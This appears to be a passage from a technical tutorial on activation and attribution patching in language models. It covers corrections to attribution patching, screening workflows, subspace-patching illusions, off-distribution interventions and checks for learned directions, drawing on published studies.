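*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes but changes what the backward pass computes. It replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output score among its components using a separate rule for each type of layer. The backward pass treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested, and does the same with the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function.

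They tested the method on 100 pairs of IOI prompts by measuring its correlation with real activation patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each cell gives plain attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
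| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where plain attribution patching is weakest. Estimates for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small became slightly worse, and all estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, remained poor. On a separate grammar task in a very small model, circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients. The main drawback of relevance patching is that researchers must choose suitable rules for each architecture.

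### Adding the curvature

The linear estimate is the first term of a Taylor series, so an obvious improvement is to include the next one. Write $\delta$ for the change in the activation and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The corrected estimate of Zhang and Wang is

$$\nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without building the full matrix. In the sigmoid example, the new term adds 0.54, which raises the estimate from 0.14 to 0.69. But if the activation starts at −10 instead of −4, the curve there is so flat that the corrected estimate is only 0.005, while the true change is 0.98.

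The same term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla m \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the linear estimate is reliable, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score in the sigmoid example is 3.9. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

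Their main finding is that the curvature behind a neuron's error comes mostly from the whole network downstream of the neuron, rather than from its own activation function. In the three models they compared, the downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction. They conclude that fixes aimed at a single non-linear step, including those in AtP\*, can remove only part of the error.

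They tested the correction on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column splits the change into five smaller steps and applies the correction at each:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M), IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
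| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the change in activations was too large for a single correction, which overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps barely helped. In those prompts, a random token replaced one word, which is a cruder corruption than the name swap in the IOI prompts.

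In GPT-2 Small, for example, head 4.11 ranks 7th of 144 heads by activation patching on the IOI task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who looked only at the top 20 would miss it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, and the correction moves the head up to 12th.

The correction is worthwhile only if one calculation covers many components, because a real patch of a single component takes just one forward pass. Zhang and Wang calculate it for all components together, which takes 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. However, the shared product $H\delta$ also contains interactions between components, which a real patch of one component would not include.

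### A model where the estimate failed

These tests all used language models, but Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction and patched the attention output of layers in the part of each model that generates the movement. Attribution patching's estimates correlated closely with the activation patching results in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but the correlation in π0.5 was not significant (r = 0.089).

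The worst errors in π0.5 came from reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right". In several layers the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while the actual patch had a strong negative effect. Leaving out these cases raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.10 to 0.25, but hardly changed the ordinary correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that researchers shouldn't assume the method works on one architecture because it worked on another. A researcher can check by actually patching a small sample of components and plotting the measured effects against the estimates.

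### Screening first, then patching

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. For this purpose, a false negative is worse than a false positive. A researcher who patches an unimportant component because it scored high discovers the error after one wasted run, but nobody patches an important component that scored low, so that error goes unnoticed.

The researcher therefore calculates the estimate for every component, ranks the components by absolute size, and runs activation patching on the top candidates in order. Only the activation patching results count as evidence. Ranking by absolute size keeps heads with large negative effects, such as the negative name movers, on the list.

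Kramár and colleagues add a check for components that the screen missed. The researcher patches random groups of the remaining components. For each component, they then compare the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of the groups that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any effect still hidden. The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together.

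Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared a new method with the screen-then-patch workflow. They had noticed that many components' errors have the same sign on a given prompt. So they used some of the real patches on a representative sample of neurons and shifted the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the sample's median error. They used the remaining patches on the top candidates, as in the existing workflow. With 256 real patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% for the same running time, and it also helped on a 32-billion-parameter model.

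The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the shift from the top candidates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others were less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in one model.

However, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the simple workflow was enough to produce a short list of important components. The more elaborate correction is useful mainly to someone who needs accurate values for thousands of components.

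A beginner working on GPT-2 Small may not need the approximation. Whole layers and residual stream positions are few enough to patch directly, and the estimate is least accurate for them. The approximation becomes worthwhile for heads at every position, for individual neurons, or for any sweep over hundreds of prompts.

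## Interpretability illusions and the limits of a successful patch

A patch can change the output as expected through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, so a successful patch does not prove that the patched activation normally carries the relevant information. Such a misleading result is most likely when researchers patch only part of an activation and use an optimiser to choose the part.

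### Patching one direction within an activation

A head or an MLP layer often carries several pieces of information, and patching its whole output swaps all of them. Much evidence suggests that models represent individual features as directions in activation space, and these directions needn't line up with single neurons. Subspace patching therefore replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or a few directions.

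Let $a$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ the activation from the other run, and $v$ a direction of length 1. Then

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big((a' - a)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The dot product gives the difference between the two activations along $v$, and the patch moves $a$ by that amount. Patching a single neuron is the special case where $v$ points along that neuron's axis.

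Researchers usually find a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS patches along a trial direction on many pairs of prompts and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patched runs give the answers that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. It optimises only for the final answer, so it does not favour directions that the model itself uses.

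### An illusion with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input. Given a number $x$, its three hidden neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first holds $x$ but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but its value is always 0.

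Suppose the network receives 1, giving hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0) using a run on 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5). The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, but the patch spreads the change equally over the first and second. Each rises by 2, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any pair of inputs, the patched output equals $x'$, the input of the run that supplies the patch.

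The patch looks perfect, but it doesn't change the neuron that carries the number. Patching the first or second neuron alone doesn't change the output. Patching both in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Only patching along the diagonal direction works, because it gives the second neuron a value that no input can produce.

### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

In the IOI circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal that mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads but, like most MLP layers, contributes little to this task.

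That layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on anything later in the model. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space, and the dimensions that do affect its output make up its row space.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among these neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had kept out of training. Each patch came from a prompt with the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model answer with the repeated name. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. At 100% the model has lost its preference for the correct name, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

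| What they patched | MLP neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the null space in the last column contains whatever the queries of the three main name movers ignore.)

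Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference, yet patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its null-space part is removed, even though that part has no effect of its own. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so the result doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

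The residual stream direction passes the same tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. At the final token, earlier layers pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend learning directions in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP layer.

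### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree about what the result means. Several of them had helped develop DAS. When they reproduced the main measurement, their residual stream direction changed 70% of answers as intended, against 4% for the MLP direction. They also accept that directions like the MLP one will be common, but they regard them as a fact about the network's geometry, which a good method ought to find.

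Their case is easiest to see in the three-neuron network. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) describe the first two neurons' activity as completely as their separate activations do. The first direction adds $x$ to the output, the second subtracts $x$, and the third neuron adds $x$, so the network computes $x - x + x$. In this description, the supposedly illusory first direction carries a real copy of the input, which the second direction normally cancels. Both descriptions give the same output for every input.

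Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network but not for GPT-2. They think heads and MLP layers are meaningful units because researchers keep finding that different components do different jobs. On the cancelling-copies view, almost every MLP layer between two communicating heads would contain a pair of signals that happen to cancel, although most layers seem to play no significant part in any one task. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model's components are the right units of explanation. If any direction is as good as any other, the MLP direction is a real discovery, but it would still mislead a researcher who wants to know which parts perform IOI on ordinary sentences.

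Wu and colleagues also object that the row-space test would reject the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Removing the null-space part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives only 20% of the effect. But this is because the vector is shorter. Rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives the full effect. The rescaled row-space part of (1, 1, 0) does too, because a network with a single output has only one row-space direction, so the test can't distinguish the two vectors in this example. Wu and colleagues are still right that a good direction may extend into the null space, since natural activations usually do.

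The evidence from real models is also disputed. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, Alpaca, the figure was about 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads normally share this signal, so a single component that supplies almost half of the change is important.

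The second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is weaker because it trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may only have found a direction that produces the other answer. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new prompts for testing.

Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The published version keeps the word "illusion" and the advice to use the residual stream.

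### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The value of 2 in the dormant neuron is an extreme case of an off-distribution state. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that milder cases are hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

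They also measured the problem in language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. A whole activation copied from a real run is natural on its own, unlike one corrupted with Gaussian noise, but it may still not fit the rest of the run that receives it.

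Such divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, as when it lies in their null space. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a small network sums the outputs of three neurons and classifies the input as "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to a "B" example, which raises the total to 0.5 and changes the classification to "A". That total comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

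A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives "C", a third answer that the context alone would not produce. Grant and colleagues therefore advise testing a patch in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations outside the null space. Adding a penalty to DAS can reduce this divergence, but they warn that even a smaller divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

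### Testing the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can become active when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. If a patch succeeds but the model's answer changes back once the pathways are switched off, the patch worked by the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen ran 1.4 million patches on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing a singular or plural verb.

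In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably show whether the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each distance measure by the chance that it places a wrong-mechanism success farther from natural activations than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

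Their own detector reruns the patched model while keeping every MLP neuron after the patch within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When the pathway used an unusual combination of 128 neurons, each within its normal range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in most, but not all, of these cases.

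DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on that pathway. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 Small to 76% in the largest model.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. No successful patch of a whole residual stream vector depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, and at most 0.8% of successful patches with ordinary DAS did. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from using either the direction it had originally found or the main direction of natural variation, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended heavily on such neurons. The same check catches 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway pushes neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stays within its range. The low rates in unmodified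 models are therefore little evidence about whether patches succeed through unusual combinations of in-range values.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching a learned direction regularly has more effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions, scores a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. For this reason, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) questions whether a larger effect is a sign that a feature has been isolated more cleanly, as researchers often assume.

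They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the three-neuron network, where changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and the third neuron changes it by +4, −4 and +4 respectively. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

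Standard DAS tends to select such parts because it is trained to make the effect as large as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Standard DAS had a far larger effect, moving the output three times as far in Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film-review task. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the true effect. Inside the models, standard DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most locations, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect.

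Patching a trustworthy direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In the IOI experiment, the trustworthy residual stream direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. However, the extra 17 points are not evidence in the direction's favour.

### Checks for a learned direction

A beginner who patches only whole heads, layers and residual stream positions avoids most of these problems, though backup heads can still respond to the patch. Anyone who reports a learned direction can run several checks on a small model. Wu and colleagues trained each of their directions on 200 prompt pairs in under a minute on one GPU.

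1. Patch the whole activation at the same place, with the same prompts and metric. Be suspicious of a direction that works where the whole activation does nothing.
2. If the direction lies among MLP neurons, project it onto the row space of the layer's output matrix, rescale it to length 1 and patch again. A fall like the one from 46.7% to 13.5% is a warning; one from 140.7% to 127.5% is not.
3. Replace the MLP layer's weights with random ones and search again. If the search still succeeds, the original result says little about what the layer has learned.
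4. Test on names and sentence templates that played no part in training, and report how often the answer changes as well as the average logit difference.
5. Record each later MLP neuron's range over natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Then repeat the patch with the neurons held within those ranges. If much of the effect disappears, the patch probably relies on unusual activity. If it doesn't, an unusual combination of normal values is still possible.

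### What a sound result leaves open

A patch that passes every check still describes the model only on the prompts tested. Nanda distinguishes specific work, which explains a component on a narrow set of inputs, from general work, which would let a researcher predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Patching tends to produce specific explanations because it starts from a chosen pair of similar prompts. The IOI study, for example, covered only simple sentences of one kind, and the heads it identified may do something quite different in other text.

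Nanda treats completeness as separate from generality. Research on induction heads, which continue repeated text, was fairly general because it tested them on random tokens and across the training data. But it was incomplete because it described heads that match one previous token, while real induction heads also match several tokens more loosely. To make a patching result more general, Nanda suggests running the component on random text and checking whether the explanation predicts its behaviour at moderate as well as the highest activations.

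Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help change it, either. Meng and colleagues used patching to locate facts in GPT models, then edited those facts with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix. But Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated a ROME edit by intervening on a single direction among the MLP neurons. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the fact was stored, though it is not a flaw in an editing method, whose purpose is to alter the model.
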